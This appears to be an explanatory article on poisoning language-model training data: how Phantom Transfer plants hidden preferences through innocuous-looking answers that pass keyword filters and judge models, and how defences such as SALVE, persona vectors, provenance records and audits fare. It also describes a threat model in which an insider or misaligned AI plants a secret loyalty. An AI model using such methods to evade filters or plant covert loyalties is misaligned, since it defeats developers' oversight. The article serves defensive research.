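Lists of numbers are unusual training data, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, obtained a similar effect with everyday instructions, such as requests to explain a term or fix a sentence. A teacher model with a hidden liking for some target wrote very short answers to 52,000 instructions from a public dataset. The researchers then deleted every answer in which a keyword list or a judge model found any trace of the target. The remaining answers look like training data for a concise assistant. For example, the teacher answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

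The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, from three developers. In nearly every combination, the student named the target as its favourite far more often after training, while students trained on concise answers from an unbiased teacher almost never did. Transfer to other models varied widely. After training on answers meant to promote Reagan, Qwen3 named him 96% of the time and Gemma 4 only 6%.

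Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter and a judge model, each in an ordinary and an informed version. The informed word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack. The word filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned answers, and the judges flagged between 0.1% and 5.8%. On clean answers, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, a higher rate than the judge's on poisoned answers.

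The same filters mostly did well against older attacks. The ordinary versions of both filters caught every example of a backdoor that used a fixed trigger word. The informed judge also caught every example of two subtler attacks built from innocuous facts. The informed word filter caught every example of one of those two attacks but missed the other entirely.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on what each defence left.

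| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Informed word filter | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Informed judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
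| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so a difference of ten points may be chance. Paraphrasing at least halved this model's preference for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect here when they call it marginal. But it did not reduce the preference for the United Kingdom, and it worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1, where mentions of Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. The classifier, which was trained on samples of the actual poison, eliminated only one of the four preferences.

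### A dataset with no clean majority

In most of these experiments, every answer in the training set came from the biased teacher. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and the other two screens based on text representations look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, but here the poisoned examples were the majority.

Draganov and colleagues also left out the training step that normally lets spectral signatures and SPECTRE detect poison. They took features from a general-purpose text model instead of a network trained on the suspect data, and they did not check these four screens against older attacks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the screens would work in their usual form on a mostly clean dataset.

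The word filter and the judge could not lower the poison's share of the data, because every answer was poisoned. The attack's strength depended on that share. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Discarding nine tenths of the answers would therefore leave a smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned, and a filter could succeed only by removing the most influential answers.

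The effect here depends on the poison's share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor needed a roughly fixed number of documents. One possible reason is that a trigger phrase never occurs in clean data, so no clean examples counteract the poison, while every answer from an unbiased source counteracts a general preference.

If that is right, someone who slips a few hundred such answers into a large mixed dataset will probably achieve little. The risk is greater when a supplier provides a whole fine-tuning dataset, or when a developer generates one with a model that someone has tampered with. Mixing in data from other sources would then weaken the attack but wouldn't identify the poisoned examples.

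The test closest to a mixed dataset was a backdoor version with 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. It taught models to favour Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and the backdoor still worked after both the informed judge and paraphrasing were applied. In most poisoning studies, however, the attacker controls far less than half the data.

The informed judge's detection rate was low partly because the researchers had already used the same judge model, with similar information about the attack, to delete suspicious answers while preparing the poison. The test is fair, since an adaptive attacker would do the same, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers contain no visible trace. Feng and colleagues report that a follow-up investigation found visible traces in them, and found that model judges and people can often identify the preference by reading the data.

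Draganov and colleagues themselves considered the answers benign, but they did not formally test human reviewers. How well reviewers can detect poison may depend on its type. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* argues that people can get better at spotting some harmful datasets by learning how models generalize from them, but it offers no comparable prospect of improvement for subliminal learning.

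The planted preferences, such as naming Reagan as a favourite person, were also mild compared with behaviour like sabotaging someone's code. Cloud and colleagues had transmitted more general misbehaviour between copies of one model, but Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question which complex behaviours can spread in these ways.

### Scoring data by what it would teach

If the poison looks normal, a defender can ask how training on it would change the model. Persona vectors, which researchers proposed in 2025, offer one way to estimate this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. To find it, the defender averages the activations while the model displays the trait, does the same while it doesn't, and subtracts. A training response y to a prompt x then gets the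 score

s(x, y) = [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v,

where v is the persona vector, a stands for the average activations over a response, and y₀ is the response the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the example would pull the model towards the trait. Averaging the scores over a dataset turns this into a group test.

The vectors seem stable enough for this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. But the defender needs a vector for each trait, and few would have thought to prepare one for Catholicism.

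An experiment by Draganov and colleagues also suggests that such a score may not predict the effect well. They built a vector for each target's hidden sentiment, used it to push a teacher model's answers openly towards the target, and trained student models on the results. In most settings, the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Answers that openly expressed the sentiment had less effect on the students than answers from which the researchers had removed every visible trace of it. Draganov and colleagues call this result confusing.

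*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works without the defender naming the trait first. It breaks a model's activations into separate concepts, then tests which ones differ significantly between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset. Applied to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, the method pointed to a weakening of safeguards, and models trained on Dolci were indeed easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

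They also tested poisoning by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts to express a trait such as overconfidence or formality, which was enough to teach the model the trait. They then compared four countermeasures, using a known direction for each trait. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits, which are spread over a whole response. Leaving the data intact and changing the training signal worked more consistently. Removing this kind of poison may therefore be the wrong remedy, even when it can be detected.

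A third approach treats the whole dataset as a clue to the instruction behind it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, reason that if a hidden instruction shaped the teacher's answers, no other instruction will predict those answers as well. Their method, SALVE, searches for it in three steps:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and learn a list of numbers that stands in for the instruction and makes the dataset as predictable as possible.
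2. Ask the model to put those numbers into words.
3. Build up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

SALVE produced an instruction that named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs on 10,000 number sequences from teacher models instructed to love a particular animal. The model's average loss on the data was 0.516 with its normal instruction, 0.410 with the teacher's true instruction and 0.437 with the one SALVE found. A reader would learn nothing from any single sequence, but the full set was enough to identify the animal.

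SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had failed to change a student. This is useful because the same data can be harmless under one training method and effective under another, as the experiments with cat-loving teachers showed.

SALVE can detect poison that contains no altered or newly written text. In an attack called logit-linear selection, the attacker chooses pairs from an existing preference dataset that agree with a hidden instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way and used them to make models more sycophantic or malicious, including models unrelated to the one that did the selecting. A pointwise test has little to detect, because every pair comes from the original dataset. For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a description of the trait, while runs on randomly chosen pairs nearly always produced a generic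 instruction.

These results come from datasets that the researchers built to contain a hidden effect. A single instruction may capture only the strongest influence in the data, so SALVE could miss a small amount of poison in a large, varied collection. The recovered text can also include made-up content, such as a complaint about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. SALVE assesses a dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which examples to remove, so it is more useful for deciding whether to accept a supplier's data than for cleaning a web crawl.

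### Records and audits

Wallace and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should document where their data comes from. For data that a model wrote, a useful record would include which model wrote it and what instructions it had, since the text may not show either.

A developer can also examine the finished model. When models were asked simple questions about their likes, a judge concluded that something was wrong in 100% of evaluations after the ordinary Phantom Transfer attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. But Petri, an automated tool that questions models at length, hardly distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the poisoned model showed its preference only after a trigger.

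An audit can also miss a preference if its questions cover the wrong subject. An earlier, related report, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, describes models that trained on answers favourable to Stalin but developed a strong preference for Lenin instead.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, tests on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. Forethought's January 2026 research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* makes a similar case about a graver threat, in which an attacker gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty so that it covertly serves one person or government. If such a system later did most of a company's AI research, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system.

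In Forethought's preferred plan, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits each model after training, and prevents anyone from swapping an audited model for another. The record makes filtering more meaningful, because an attacker can't secretly add data that bypasses the filter. Auditors can also search the record when a model behaves strangely. Forethought expects that audits without such a record will eventually be insufficient, although it presents the whole note as rough and tentative.

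### Whether to keep the filter secret

Forethought also suggests that a company could restrict knowledge of how its filter works if attackers could otherwise use it to refine their poison. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs's rule that a defence should remain effective even when attackers know how it works. Wallace and colleagues state the same principle as "secrecy is not a defense".

The argument for keeping a filter secret is that an attacker with a copy can test poisoned documents before releasing them. Suppose the filter passes 10% of the poisoned documents an attacker writes, and the attack needs 250. With a copy, the attacker can write 2,500, test them in private and release only the 250 that pass, so the defender sees nothing unusual. Without a copy, the attacker has to release all 2,500, and the 2,250 that the filter catches may alert the defender. Draganov and colleagues used the first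 method, running a judge over their poison and keeping what passed.

Keeping the filter secret also has drawbacks. Employees and AI systems inside the company are the most likely to learn how it works, and Forethought lists both as possible attackers. Outsiders can guess that the filter resembles published ones, and poison that passes several of those may well pass the secret one too. Independent researchers can't look for weaknesses in a filter they know nothing about.

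The two positions differ less than they appear to. Under Forethought's research plan, researchers first test filters against testers who can study them and try again. They turn to secrecy only if the defenders can't win otherwise, and they have to show that it is necessary. A company that followed this plan would know how its filter performs if the details leak.

The company could also publish the method and keep secret only the parts that are easy to replace, such as the clean reference data or a random choice of which screens to run on each batch. These would serve as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the company could change them after a leak without designing a new filter.
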